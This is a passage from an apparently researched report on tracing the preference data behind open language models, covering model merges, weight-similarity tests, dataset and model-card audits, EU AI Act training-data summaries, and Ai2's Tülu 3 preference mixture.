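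Only the oldest and simplest method, task arithmetic, reliably improved on the base model. It adds up the changes and scales the total by a chosen factor $\lambda$, giving $\theta = \theta_0 + \lambda \sum_i \Delta_i$. The more elaborate methods, some of which are designed to keep conflicting changes from interfering, typically brought no notable improvement. Hitit and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly fail to extract what is useful from a mixed set of models.

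This makes it less likely that merging itself produced the high scores of the top merges of early 2024, and more likely that selection and contaminated parent models contributed a lot. It is weaker evidence about the preferences a merge inherits. A merge that scores no better than its base model may still have inherited its parents' tendency to write long answers, which benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning hardly measure.

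Labonne's automatic merging program produced a less controlled sample. It picked two models at random from the leaderboard's top 20 and merged them with slerp 40% of the time and DARE-TIES otherwise. kosti analysed 110 of the results and found that TruthfulQA scores tended to be lower where scores on the other benchmarks were higher. If merges differed only in how much overall quality they inherited, all the scores would rise together. DARE-TIES also produced slightly more bad models than slerp, but kosti considered the sample too small for a fair comparison. Some DARE-TIES merges are probably missing from the sample, since 61 of the 110 used slerp, when about 44 would be expected.

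Safety tuning is a harder case because the parents may have been trained toward opposite behavior. If one parent learned to refuse dangerous requests and the other trained on pairs like Bagel's toxic-dpo, an even merge keeps half of each change, and the two may largely cancel. Further fine-tuning won't necessarily restore the refusals. Plain SFT has no penalty for moving away from what earlier preference tuning taught, and DPO's penalty holds the model close to the merge, where the preference for refusing is already weak. The cards for the four models in the table report tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness but not refusals, so any caution the ancestors had could have been lost without changing a published score.

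### Recovering a parent without its card

Even without a card, a model's weights hold evidence of its parents. Anyone who has the common base model can subtract it from the suspected parent and from the child, and measure how closely the two changes point in the same direction. The usual measure is the cosine:

$$\cos(\Delta_{\text{child}}, \Delta_P) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{child}} \cdot \Delta_P}{|\Delta_{\text{child}}|\,|\Delta_P|}$$

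The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. If P and another model have changes of equal size in unrelated directions, an even merge of the two has a cosine of 0.71 with P. After a second even merge, with another unrelated model whose change is as large as P's, the cosine is still 0.41, which would be hard to get by chance across billions of weights.

A high cosine is good evidence that two models are related, but it doesn't show which came first, and sibling models can be as similar as a parent and child. Developers who separately train the same base model on the same data may also end up with similar changes. This is a real source of false alarms because so many models have Intel's pairs in their training history.

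*PhyloLM*, an online map of language models, gives each pair of models a similarity between 0 and 1 and arranges the models in a tree. A similarity of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance of descent. A tree also doesn't suit merged models well, because they have more than one parent.

Published merge settings allow a much stricter test. Someone with both parents can run the merge again and check whether the result matches the published weights. Marcoro14 fails this test only because one parent is gone, but the sum can also be run backwards:

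$$\theta_{\text{Marcoroni}} \approx \frac{\theta_{\text{Marcoro14}} - t\,\theta_{\text{Merge-14}}}{1-t}$$

According to the settings, $t$ is 0 for the attention weights of the first layer and the feed-forward weights of the last, so Marcoro14 should contain exact copies of those parts of the deleted Marcoroni model. Where $t$ is 1, it contains nothing from Marcoroni. Where $t$ is between 0 and 1, rounding is the main obstacle to recovering Marcoroni's weights. The merge stored its weights in a format with two to three significant digits, in which a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.0001. Dividing by $1-t$ enlarges the rounding errors, and the change from Marcoroni's DPO may well be smaller than one step. TheBloke's compressed copy could confirm a rough reconstruction, though it also has rounding errors. Even a perfect reconstruction would recover only the weights, not the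 list of preference pairs used in the DPO.

Small configuration files can help too. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) studied 317,133 models and found that more than half lacked a licence or a record of how the developer had made the model from its parent. They trained classifiers to fill in such gaps from a model's tags and the names of the settings in its `config.json` file, which a model needs to load.

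The new classifiers got the model type right 97.7% of the time and the pipeline tag, which describes the model's task, 91.3% of the time. Older methods, which copy information from neighbouring models, gave no answer for 7.5% to 16.6% of models. The classifiers always give an answer, so their output doesn't show which answers are wrong. Errors also accumulate along a chain. If each step independently has a 90% chance of being right, a four-step chain has only a 66% chance of being right throughout.

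Filling in the gaps raised the number of chains in which every step has a known method from 31,795 to 131,788. Many merges that had seemed to stand alone turned out to belong to longer sequences, as Marcoro14 does. But the method can't identify preference data, because two models tuned with DPO on different pairs can have identical settings. Ajibode and colleagues also use only the names of the settings, though the values could help identify a model's parent. In their own example file, from a chatbot called rockchatbot, one value is the name of another model, `microsoft/DialoGPT-small`, which is presumably the parent.

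### Testing for particular preference pairs

A membership test tries to determine whether a model was trained on particular examples. For DPO data, one can compare the shifts $s(y)$ of the chosen and rejected answers, as with Anthropic's pairs, but the result means little without comparable pairs that the model wasn't trained on.

Argilla's two training runs happen to provide such a comparison. The run that stopped after 200 steps trained on only some of the pairs. If the training program shuffled the pairs, the used and unused ones differ only by chance, and anyone who can recover the order can tell which are which. A test's false-positive rate is then the share of unused pairs it wrongly marks as used, and its false-negative rate is the share of used pairs it misses.

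Beagle14 is the natural reference model for NeuralBeagle, since the two differ only by Labonne's final round of DPO. The pairs that Argilla's filter removes could serve as a rough control group. If NeuralBeagle's shifts were clearly larger on the pairs that pass the filter, Labonne probably applied it. The removed pairs would be a poorer control than Argilla's unseen pairs, because the filter removes ties and low-scoring answers, which would show smaller shifts anyway.

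Marcoroni's preference pairs would be hard to detect in NeuralBeagle with the same test. Two merges have weakened the effect of Marcoroni's DPO, and later DPO has masked it. The ideal reference model, a NeuralBeagle made without Marcoroni's DPO, doesn't exist. Leaderboard users tested Marcoroni's relatives for exposure to benchmark questions instead. In *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets*, one user reported a score of 0.95 for trinity-v1 on GSM8K, with Mistral-7B as the reference. That suggests exposure to mathematics questions like those in GSM8K, but it doesn't show which preference dataset trinity's ancestors were trained on.

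Even a test with known error rates can mislead when few models have used the dataset. A test might catch 60% of the models trained on a set of pairs and wrongly flag 5% of the rest. If 100 of 200 models used the pairs, it flags 60 correctly and 5 wrongly. If only 10 of the 200 used them, it flags 6 correctly and 9 or 10 wrongly, so most of the flagged models never used the pairs. Choosing which models to test by their ancestry, as HDiffusion did with the leaderboard's top 20, makes it considerably more likely that a flag is correct.

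## What audits of datasets and counts of model cards have found

Tracing NeuralBeagle meant reading about a dozen model cards by hand, and part of the trace ended at a deleted repository. Several research groups have measured how common such gaps are across the Hub. Some started from datasets and traced the text back to the people, websites and models that produced it. Others collected the metadata of every public model and counted how often it lists a dataset or a parent model. They found that the metadata lists a dataset for between a tenth and two fifths of models, depending on which models are counted.

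### Auditing the datasets

The Data Provenance Initiative is a group of AI researchers and lawyers who document where training data comes from. Its first audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), examined 44 popular collections of fine-tuning data, which contain 1,858 datasets. The journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* later published the audit as *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

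Annotators recorded where each dataset appears on sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, its licence, its languages and tasks, the length of its texts, who created it and where the text originally came from. GPT-4 listed the topics in a sample of 100 examples. To find the original sources, volunteers went through about 500 papers, because people who repackage a dataset often cite only the collection they took it from.

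The annotators also labelled each collection's format, and the closest label to preference data was "response ranking". They gave it to five of the 44 collections: Anthropic's HH-RLHF, OpenAI's summary comparisons, WebGPT, Stanford's SHP and HC3, which pairs human answers with ChatGPT's. Meta trained Llama 2-Chat's reward models on all of these except HC3, but the reported sizes differ. Mahari and colleagues count 349,000 dialogues in SHP, while Meta counted 74,882 comparisons. For OpenAI's summaries, Mahari and colleagues count 93,000 and Meta 176,625. The units and the filtering probably differ, so size is a poor way to recognise a dataset.

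To determine each dataset's licence, the annotators gathered every licence that any site gave for it, then looked for one that its authors had attached to the data itself. They found no such licence for 31% of the datasets, while Hugging Face listed no licence for 69%. The table compares the annotators' findings with Hugging Face's listings for all 1,858 datasets.

| Licence the annotators found | Datasets | Hugging Face: commercial use allowed | Hugging Face: no licence | Hugging Face: non-commercial or academic |
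|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use allowed | 856 | 176 | 677 | 3 |
| None | 570 | 164 | 395 | 11 |
| Non-commercial | 352 | 113 | 152 | 87 |
| Academic only | 80 | 9 | 65 | 6 |

Hugging Face's licence entry matched the annotators' in only 35% of cases. Most of the mismatches are blanks, which a careful company can notice and investigate. A label that allows commercial use when the dataset's creators forbade it is more dangerous. Hugging Face had such a label on 122 of the 462 datasets it listed as open to commercial use, or about a quarter. For another 164 of the 462, the annotators found no licence for the data. Mahari and colleagues think contributors often mistake the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data.

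They also report that Hugging Face's licences were too permissive for 27% of the datasets. That figure counts 217 restricted-use datasets as too permissive because Hugging Face listed no licence for them. A missing licence doesn't grant permission, although some users may act as if it does.

Some of the restrictions are open to dispute. Mahari and colleagues treat OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its models' output to develop competing models, as a non-commercial licence. These terms accounted for 12.3% of the licences they recorded. UltraFeedback would come under the same rule because GPT-4 generated all its ratings. But the terms are a contract between OpenAI and its users, so they may not bind someone who only downloads what another person generated.

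Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, extended the audit to 3,717 text datasets in 108 collections, and added speech and video. They looked for the SFT and DPO datasets behind popular open models when choosing text datasets, so their selection should cover preference data better. They also recorded the terms attached to each dataset's sources. Measured in tokens (the word fragments that models read), only 21% of the text has a non-commercial licence, but 99.8% has at least one source that restricts commercial use. A few huge collections can dominate a count of tokens, so the second figure doesn't mean that nearly every dataset has a restricted source. It does show that a permissive licence on a dataset's page is weak evidence about the terms of its sources.

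Neither audit shows which models were trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons. Developers decide whether to train on a dataset after it is published, usually without telling its makers. The first audit's closest record of use is a count of citations and downloads. HH-RLHF had about 82,000 downloads a month in September 2023, but many of those may have come from people who only looked at the data, or from one training script run many times. Chehbouni and colleagues wrote in 2024 that more than 200 models had been trained on it.

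Once a tracer has found a dataset's name on a model's card, the audits can show where the dataset came from. Mahari and colleagues also built a tool that writes a "data provenance card", which lists the sources, creators and licences of any chosen datasets, much like a bibliography. A developer who combines several datasets can join their cards. If developers attached these provenance cards to their models, the link from model to dataset would also be on record, but somebody has to choose to do that for every model.

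### What dataset cards leave out

A dataset's card should be the easiest place to learn who judged the answers. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined all 24,065 datasets that were on the Hub in March 2023. About 58% had a README file, but nearly half of those files were empty, so only 7,433 datasets (30.9%) had any text on their card. These datasets received 95% of all downloads, so a popular dataset's card will usually have some text.

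Hugging Face suggests five sections for a dataset card. Yang and colleagues found all five on 86.0% of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets, but on only 7.9% of the cards for datasets that nobody had downloaded. These counts can't establish whether good cards attract users or users push the makers of popular datasets to write better cards.

For preference data, the most useful section of a dataset card is the one on how the dataset was created, which is meant to describe the annotators and their instructions. Yang and colleagues found that this section gets little text at every level of popularity. The section on considerations for using the data, meant for biases and other limits, makes up just 2.1% of the text on the 100 most popular cards. Someone who wants to know whether a rater's guidelines favoured long or short answers will therefore often have to look for a paper.

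The method may undercount good documentation. A program searched for the exact section titles that Hugging Face suggests, so a card with the same facts under different headings would look incomplete. The snapshot is also older than UltraFeedback and Nectar, and most of the datasets in it were not preference data.

### How many models name a dataset

In July 2024, Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2024) collected the metadata of 760,460 models and 175,000 datasets for *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation, Supply Chain*. Only 75,516 of the models, or 9.9%, had a dataset listed, although nearly all of them must have been trained on one. Of those 75,516, 85% had exactly one dataset listed, and the most listed for any model was 287.

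HH-RLHF was the sixth most liked dataset on the Hub at the time, but it isn't among the ten that models named most often. The tenth, a set of news sentences with labelled names, was named 880 times, so HH-RLHF was named less often than that. The top of the list consists of older datasets for language tests, speech and images. A preference dataset can be well known among developers of chat models and still rarely be named in model metadata.

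Stalnaker and colleagues also found 34,159 dataset declarations, containing 4,755 different names, that matched no public dataset on the Hub. Some of the datasets had probably been deleted or made private, or were never on Hugging Face. Other entries look like typos, descriptions or usernames. In Laufer and colleagues' later and larger collection, the most common entry in the `datasets` field was `imagefolder`, the name of a general tool for loading a folder of images, so it could refer to any images.

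Stalnaker and colleagues left unmatched names out of their analysis, so the 9.9% may be too low. Even if each of the 34,159 unmatched declarations came from a different model that named nothing else, the share would rise only to 14.4%. The gaps are therefore mostly blank fields, not names that a program failed to recognise. Some of the missing information appears elsewhere, as with LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO, whose card names Nectar in a sentence. When Stalnaker and colleagues read the cards of 100 popular models with no licence in their tags, they found a licence elsewhere for 16, most often on a linked GitHub page. If the same pattern holds for dataset names, reading the cards and links would recover some of them but far from all.

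Links between models had gaps of their own. About 15.4% of the models named a parent, and Stalnaker and colleagues ran into several kinds of faulty reference:

- They found 596 models whose owners had changed the model's name or their own. The cards of later models kept the old name, and the only way to match the two was often to see where Hugging Face redirected the old address.
- In 16,477 cases, a card gave a parent's name without its owner. "roberta-base" usually means Facebook's model, but 39 other models had the same name. Stalnaker and colleagues assumed that the author meant the most popular one.
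- In 1,416 cases, an author had entered a model in the field for datasets. This could be a mistake, or it could mean that the developer trained on text which that model had written.
- There were 675 models that named themselves as their own parent.

The third case matters for preference data because a model may have written a dataset's answers or chosen between them. A developer who had Starling-7B rank the egg answers might reasonably want to credit it, and the metadata has no better place to do so.

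Not every model card is useful. Laufer and colleagues found a card for 67% of their 1.86 million models. Models that belong to a family tree almost always have one, but a parent's card is on average about twice as long as its child's. About 30% of derivative models have a card with the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Laufer and colleagues found this wording on fine-tunes and adapters, and they attribute it to the software used to make those models.

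Shorter cards aren't necessarily worse for tracing. A training program that loads a dataset by name can record that name in the metadata, which a developer might forget to do. But the program can also leave the field out, as the TRL cards described earlier show. Shorter cards tend to lack the explanations a person would write, such as Argilla's account of why it chose new winners for UltraFeedback.

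### Bills of materials for models

A software bill of materials is the software industry's standard machine-readable inventory of a program's components and their licences. It lets a company check quickly whether it uses a part with a known security flaw. An AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, extends this to a model's datasets, parent models and documentation. In principle, one could search AIBOMs for every model that used a faulty version of UltraFeedback.

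In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) tested how well the Hub's existing records could fill in AI bills of materials. From a snapshot of 2.9 million models, they kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. A program from OWASP, a software security nonprofit, then read each model's page, produced a bill of materials and scored its completeness out of 100. The average score was 54.3, and no model scored above 68.7.

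Among models with more than 100 downloads, 38,542, or 39.35%, had an entry in the dataset field. That is four times the 9.9% that Stalnaker and colleagues found across all models, but models with more than 100 downloads made up only about 3% of the 2026 snapshot. If 9.9% of all models still named a dataset, the rate among the rest would be about 8.9%, so the two results are compatible. A model that people use is therefore more likely to name a dataset than the Hub's overall average suggests, though the chance is still below 50%.

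The scores are a weak guide to the quality of the records. Nearly every inventory had a description of the model, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions were more than filler. Seven of the fields for model-card information, including the one for intended use, were empty for every model. Some of the cards very likely described an intended use, so the program probably failed to find or copy some of the information in them. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the program's limits may affect the results.

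Many of the 269 models with the top score were compressed copies of well-known models. Their uploaders didn't need to train anything and could have copied good metadata from the originals. A company using the score to choose a well-documented model might therefore pick a copy over the original. A count of models trained on a dataset would also have to exclude such copies, as the automatic notice about UltraFeedback showed.

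### Building a graph from incomplete records

In *HuggingGraph*, Rahman, Gao and Ji (2025) tried to recover links missing from the metadata. Their program first collects what the Hub's API provides. It then fills in missing links from the Hub's web pages that list all models derived from a given parent. Finally, it searches the text of the cards for phrases such as "fine-tuned from Llama-2" and extracts the names of models and datasets.

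The text search is the most promising step for preference data because it could in principle find links that appear only in a card's prose, such as the one from LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO to Nectar. It could also repeat a card's mistakes, such as the wrong version of UltraFeedback in the text of Zephyr's card. None of Rahman and colleagues' six research questions is about how often the extracted links are right.

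As of June 2025, the graph built by Rahman and colleagues had 402,654 models and datasets and 462,524 links. Users can trace forward from a parent to everything built on it, or backward from a model to its sources. Starting from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Rahman and colleagues reached 7,544 later models. The longest backward path they report runs through 39 earlier fine-tunes.

They report that just 2.79% of the 1.8 million models on the Hub provide a model tree. But their graph contains about 305,000 fine-tunes, adapters, merges and compressed copies, which is 17% of those models and close to the 15.4% that Stalnaker and colleagues found with a named parent. The 2.79% therefore probably measures something narrower than whether a parent is on record. They also found cards for 15% of 450,000 datasets, half the share that had a non-empty card in 2023, although the number of datasets with cards had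 grown about ninefold.

The links from datasets to models have a more serious fault. Rahman and colleagues' list of the ten datasets that trained the most models consists entirely of models, including Mistral-v0.1 (first, at 1,093), TinyLlama, open_llama_3b and Starling-LM-7B-alpha. The list divides each total into fine-tunes, adapters, compressed copies and merges, so it probably counts models derived from these models. Five of the entries are exactly 300, which suggests the program stopped reading a page of results at some limit. The list therefore doesn't show which datasets have shaped the most models.

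The graph's record of change over time is more informative. From late June to mid-July 2025, the Hub gained about 3,843 models a day and lost about 779 models and 233 datasets a day. Some of the deleted models were presumably failed experiments, but others had models derived from them, as Marcoroni-7B-v3 did. Daily copies of the graph could keep at least the names and links of these models, which a graph rebuilt from scratch every year would lose.

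### Disclosure among the most downloaded models

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) weights models by downloads, so that an abandoned test doesn't count as much as Llama 3. The researchers obtained the Hub's download history from June 2020 to August 2025 and took the 200 most downloaded models of each week. The resulting 2,875 models account for about half of all downloads. Paid annotators then researched each model and recorded, among other things, whether its developers had disclosed the training data and whether other people could obtain it.

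| Share of downloads | 2022 and earlier | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data disclosed and available | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| Training data disclosed but unavailable | 2.1% | 1.2% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Training data not disclosed | 9.8% | 23.4% | 31.6% | 43.1% |

In 2025, for the first time, models with undisclosed training data had more downloads than models whose data was disclosed and available. This is partly because people now download different kinds of models. Until 2022, most downloads went to small models for classifying or comparing texts, in the style of Google's BERT. By 2025, large chat models from companies such as DeepSeek made up a much bigger share, so the table doesn't show that the same developers became more secretive.

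It also provides little information about preference tuning. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, models that used reinforcement learning from human feedback received only 4.1% of the sampled downloads in 2025, and 0.1% up to 2022. For most sampled models, "training data" must mean pretraining text or labelled examples. A developer could also disclose one kind of data but not the other, as Meta did in its Llama 2 paper.

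Downloads have also shifted toward repackaged copies of other people's models, which makes tracing harder. Three repackagers, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, together received more than 22% of the downloads of recently created models. Someone who starts from one of these copies has to find the original model before looking for its training data.

Competition may be another reason developers don't document their datasets. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI in the OSS*, studied 789 models from the first Open LLM Leaderboard and found that those with higher scores were less likely to have documentation of their risks and limitations. Documenting risks is different from documenting datasets, and many of the top models were merges, whose cards tend to be short anyway. Still, the result is consistent with the earlier complaint that flagging on the leaderboard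 hurt open developers most.

### The odds of a complete path

Tracing a preference to its source usually takes more than one record. Stalnaker and colleagues could reconstruct 53,151 chains of models, with a median length of four models. To find out who taught a model to prefer long answers, a reader needs the model's card to list its parent, the parent's card to list a preference dataset, that dataset's card to list the original dataset from which the pairs were made, and the original's card to state who or what rated the answers.

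If each of these four records exists with a probability of 0.4, close to the rate at which downloaded models name a dataset, and if each is independent of the others, the chance that all four exist is

$$0.4^4 = 0.0256,$$

or about 2.6%. Only one trace in 39 would reach the raters. Raising the probability of each record to 0.8 would bring the figure to 41%, so even fairly good habits at every step leave most paths broken.

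Real records aren't independent, because careful developers tend to be careful about everything. In the sample that Erfan and colleagues studied, 64.93% of models with a link to a paper also named a dataset, compared with 35.35% of the others. Models with a paper made up 13.5% of the sample. Suppose that whole paths divide in the same way, with all four records coming from projects of one kind. The share of complete paths is then

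$$0.135 \times 0.6493^4 + 0.865 \times 0.3535^4 \approx 0.038.$$

That is 3.8%, compared with 2.4% for four independent records at the overall rate of 39.35%. Larger differences between projects would have a much larger effect. If each record existed with a probability of 0.7 on half of all paths and 0.1 on the other half, the average would still be 0.4, but 12% of paths would be complete. Nearly all of the complete paths would come from the better-documented half, so a researcher who studied only those would overestimate how well the Hub is documented.

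Gaps in the record can also be correlated within model families. Laufer and colleagues found that sibling models have more similar metadata than a parent and its child do, perhaps because people who fine-tune the same model often use the same software and copy the same template. If this software leaves out the dataset, it does so for all the siblings. Deleting a parent also breaks the paths of all its descendants. The deletion of Marcoroni-7B-v3 damaged the record of Marcoro14, Beagle14, NeuralBeagle and every model that people built on them. This clustering may not change the average share of complete paths, but it makes checking ten models from one family much less informative than checking ten unrelated ones.

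Copied metadata can be mistaken for independent evidence. When the uploader of a compressed model copies its parent's metadata, both cards list the same dataset, but the second card adds no evidence. If the parent's card lists the wrong version of UltraFeedback, the copies repeat the error. A developer may also leave out a dataset because the parent's card already lists it.

A trace has a fair chance of success if it starts from a model with a paper and a large organisation behind it, but will probably fail if it starts from an amateur's merge of merges, so no single probability can describe the Hub. The calculation also assumes that every existing record is correct, which the licence audit and the unmatched dataset names give good reason to doubt.

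### What EU law requires

The Hub doesn't require any of the records discussed so far, but Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who provides a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. This duty covers open models too, although the Act exempts many of them from other documentation duties. It has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission has been able to enforce the duty with fines since 2 August 2026.

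The Commission published the form for this summary in July 2025. It covers every stage of training from pretraining to post-training, including fine-tuning and alignment, so it includes preference data. But the form sorts data by source, such as public datasets, websites, users or other AI models. Providers don't have to state the stage at which they used each dataset, so the form has the same weakness as the `datasets` field on a model card.

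Providers can also leave small public datasets unnamed on the form, including preference datasets, which influence models despite their tiny volume. A provider has to name a public dataset only if it is large, which the Commission defines as more than 3%, by volume, of all the public datasets of the same type of content, such as text, that went into the model. A general description is enough for the rest. If a provider trained on public text datasets with 5 trillion tokens in total, for example, the threshold would be 150 billion tokens. A binarized UltraFeedback with 62,000 pairs of about 1,000 tokens each has 62 million tokens, or about 1/2,400 of that threshold.

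A provider that creates its own synthetic data has to give somewhat more detail on the form, including which general-purpose models generated the data, if those models are on the market. A company that had GPT-4 write and rank answers for its own use would probably have to name GPT-4. A company that downloaded UltraFeedback, whose answers GPT-4 also judged, could report it as one of many small public datasets without naming GPT-4.

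Most fine-tunes fall outside the duty. Under guidelines that the Commission also issued in July 2025, someone who modifies another provider's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original figure is unknown and the developer can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations, or about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$. Three passes of DPO over those 62,000 pairs with a 7-billion-parameter model would take roughly $10^{19}$ operations, more than 3,000 times fewer. Merging two models takes far fewer than that. A developer who exceeded the threshold would have to summarise only the data used for the modification.

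The duty therefore applies to companies such as Meta but not to hobbyists such as the makers of LeoScorpius or NeuralBeagle, whose models passed Nectar and Intel's pairs on to many others. Even for Meta, the duty may add little information about preference data. HH-RLHF is so small next to Llama 2's pretraining text that a summary could leave out its name. It is also debatable whether comparisons that trained only a reward model count as content used to train the chat model. The table of comparisons in Meta's 2023 paper, which no law required, is more detailed than such a summary would have to be.

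## The Tülu 3 preference mixture and the models that reused it

Ai2 released Tülu 3, a family of chat models built on Meta's Llama 3.1, in November 2024 and published much more about its preference data than the Hub or EU law requires. The release includes the preference pairs, the training code, and each model before and after DPO, so anyone can compute the shifts $s(y)$ on the pairs. Ai2's code documentation also has a section on reproducing the DPO run for the 8-billion-parameter model. Tracing gets harder when other developers train on the same pairs, because the dataset is a mixture of smaller ones, including UltraFeedback.

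### How Ai2 made the pairs

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) adapted the method behind UltraFeedback. Ai2 took many of the prompts from Tülu 3's SFT data and others from parts of the same sources that it had not used for SFT. It also took prompts from a version of UltraFeedback without the TruthfulQA questions, and added constraints to existing prompts. If the egg question became "How long do boiled eggs keep in the fridge? Answer in under fifteen words," the long answer would lose, however useful its advice.

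For each prompt, Ai2 drew four models at random from a pool of 22. The pool updated UltraFeedback's, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and models that were no longer available, such as WizardLM, with open ones. It included Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and OpenAI's GPT-4o (Geng and Lambert, 2026, *Research in the Wild*, lecture slides). For some prompts, one answer came from the SFT version of Tülu 3. Answers from the model being trained are called "on-policy", and they let DPO work on text the model tends to write.

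GPT-4o then rated each answer from 1 to 5 on the four qualities used in UltraFeedback. Following Argilla's rule, Ai2 paired the answer with the highest mean rating, as the chosen answer, with a random lower-rated one, as the rejected answer. GPT-4o graded some of its own answers, as GPT-4 had in UltraFeedback. If each model in the pool was equally likely to be drawn, GPT-4o answered about 18% of the prompts that went to the pool.

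### What is in the mixture

Tülu 3 has separate preference mixtures for its 8-billion, 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter models. Ai2's *Tulu 3 datasets* collection on the Hub lists the first two, and the shares below come from the counts that Lambert and colleagues give for them.

| Part | Pairs | Share of 8B mixture | Share of 70B mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT prompts, answers from other models | 96,911 | 35.7% | 29.0% |
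| SFT prompts, some answers on-policy | 19,444 | 7.2% | 5.8% |
| Prompts with added constraints | 65,530 | 24.1% | 19.6% |
| UltraFeedback (cleaned) | 41,635 | 15.3% | 12.5% |
| Synthetic prompts with constraints, written for invented personas | 19,890 | 7.3% | – |
| WildChat prompts used in SFT | 17,207 | 6.3% | 5.1% |
| WildChat prompts with constraints | 10,792 | 4.0% | 3.2% |
| WildChat prompts not used in SFT | 82,783 | – | 24.8% |
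| Total | | 271,409 | 334,302 |

A developer who reports using "the Tülu 3 preference mixture" could mean either of two mixtures. The larger one has 82,783 extra pairs from WildChat, a collection of real people's conversations with ChatGPT, but lacks the smaller one's persona prompts.

If a model's `datasets` field lists only `allenai/llama-3.1-tulu-3-8b-preference-mixture`, a reader can't tell from the name that the mixture has seven parts, that GPT-4o was the judge, or that more than a third of the pairs test whether an answer obeys an explicit constraint. To find out who wrote the UltraFeedback prompts, the reader has to go from the mixture to UltraFeedback, then to ShareGPT and the other collections UltraFeedback drew on.

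Lambert and colleagues' breakdown of the final mixture also doesn't specify whether the UltraFeedback part has the original answers and ratings or new ones for the same prompts. They experimented with both. If they kept the originals, Tülu 3 learned partly from GPT-4's 2023 judgments and from answers by models such as Llama 2-Chat; otherwise it inherited only the prompts. The mixture is public, so anyone could find out by checking whether its answers also appear in UltraFeedback.

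Dataset names can mislead here too. In the name of another Ai2 preference dataset, `allenai/tulu-3-wildchat-ultrafeedback`, "ultrafeedback" seems to refer to the method and "wildchat" to the prompts. A search for "ultrafeedback" would find this dataset but miss the full mixture, which does contain UltraFeedback.

Ai2 chose the parts of the mixture by their effect on test scores. Of the 14 combinations that Lambert and colleagues report, the best averaged 62.27 and the worst 60.54, so swapping parts made little difference. Adding distinct prompts helped, but pairing the same UltraFeedback answers in new ways did not; 383,000 pairs worked about as well as 64,000. The final mixture therefore reflects Ai2's choice of tests as well as GPT-4o's preferences.

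### How often a second judge disagrees

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared five open preference datasets in *When Data Is the Algorithm*. One is the Tülu 3 mixture, which they call TuluDPO. Judging by its size, it is the 8B version. The others are UltraFeedback, NVIDIA's HelpSteer, a set of coding pairs, and a mixture they call ORPO, made by Maxime Labonne, the developer of NeuralBeagle.

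The researchers annotated every pair with Magpie, a framework that uses a language model to label data. Llama 3.3 70B labelled each prompt's task type, difficulty, quality, language and safety. A reward model called FsfairX then scored both answers, so the researchers could check whether the chosen one scored higher.

In four of the five datasets, FsfairX scored the chosen answer higher in only 70–80% of pairs. In TuluDPO, that means it scored the rejected answer higher in 54,000 to 81,000 pairs. The coding pairs had fewer such conflicts, perhaps because a missing feature or a syntax error is easier to spot than a slightly worse explanation.

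Djuhera and colleagues call these pairs potentially misaligned, which is fair as long as "potentially" is taken seriously. Because the rejected answers in UltraFeedback and Tülu 3 are random picks, many pairs must be close calls, on which people disagree too. FsfairX may also have been trained on some of the pairs it was used to check, since it comes from the researchers behind RLHFlow, whose own mixture has UltraFeedback as its largest source. A second reward model gave broadly similar results, and so did the two general-purpose ones that *Helpful or Safe?* tried on UltraFeedback. The rate of disagreement is therefore well supported, but it doesn't show which judge was wrong.

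### What the re-curated mixture changed

Djuhera and colleagues used their labels to build a new mixture, UltraMix. They kept a pair only if its prompt was good or excellent and not very easy, and if FsfairX agreed with the label and gave the chosen answer a fairly high score. They also removed duplicates, since TuluDPO overlaps substantially with UltraFeedback. Training on the remaining 170,000 pairs gave worse results than training on TuluDPO in coding and following instructions. They then added 17,000 pairs, mainly for mathematics and code, and another 3,000 for information seeking and reasoning, with a lower bar for prompt quality. The final mixture has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO.

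The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Both went through SFT on Tülu 3's data before DPO on each dataset. IFEval tests whether a model's output meets explicit constraints.

| DPO data | Llama, average of 14 tests | Llama, TruthfulQA | Llama, IFEval | Qwen, average of 14 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 50.09 | 46.84 | 72.45 | 56.55 |
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 56.78 | 80.35 | 59.56 |
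| ORPO | 52.09 | 52.26 | 71.65 | 58.52 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 50.26 | 71.59 | 58.39 |
| HelpSteer | 50.44 | 47.43 | 73.93 | 57.02 |
| Coding pairs | 50.16 | 56.15 | 69.90 | 58.11 |
| UltraMix | 56.04 | 63.32 | 81.13 | 62.05 |

TuluDPO's lead on IFEval fits its contents, since more than a third of its pairs are built around constraints. But on Qwen, UltraFeedback also raised the IFEval score, from 68.06 to 75.74, compared with 78.04 for TuluDPO. TuluDPO is also much larger than Labonne's mixture or HelpSteer, so size could explain part of its overall lead.

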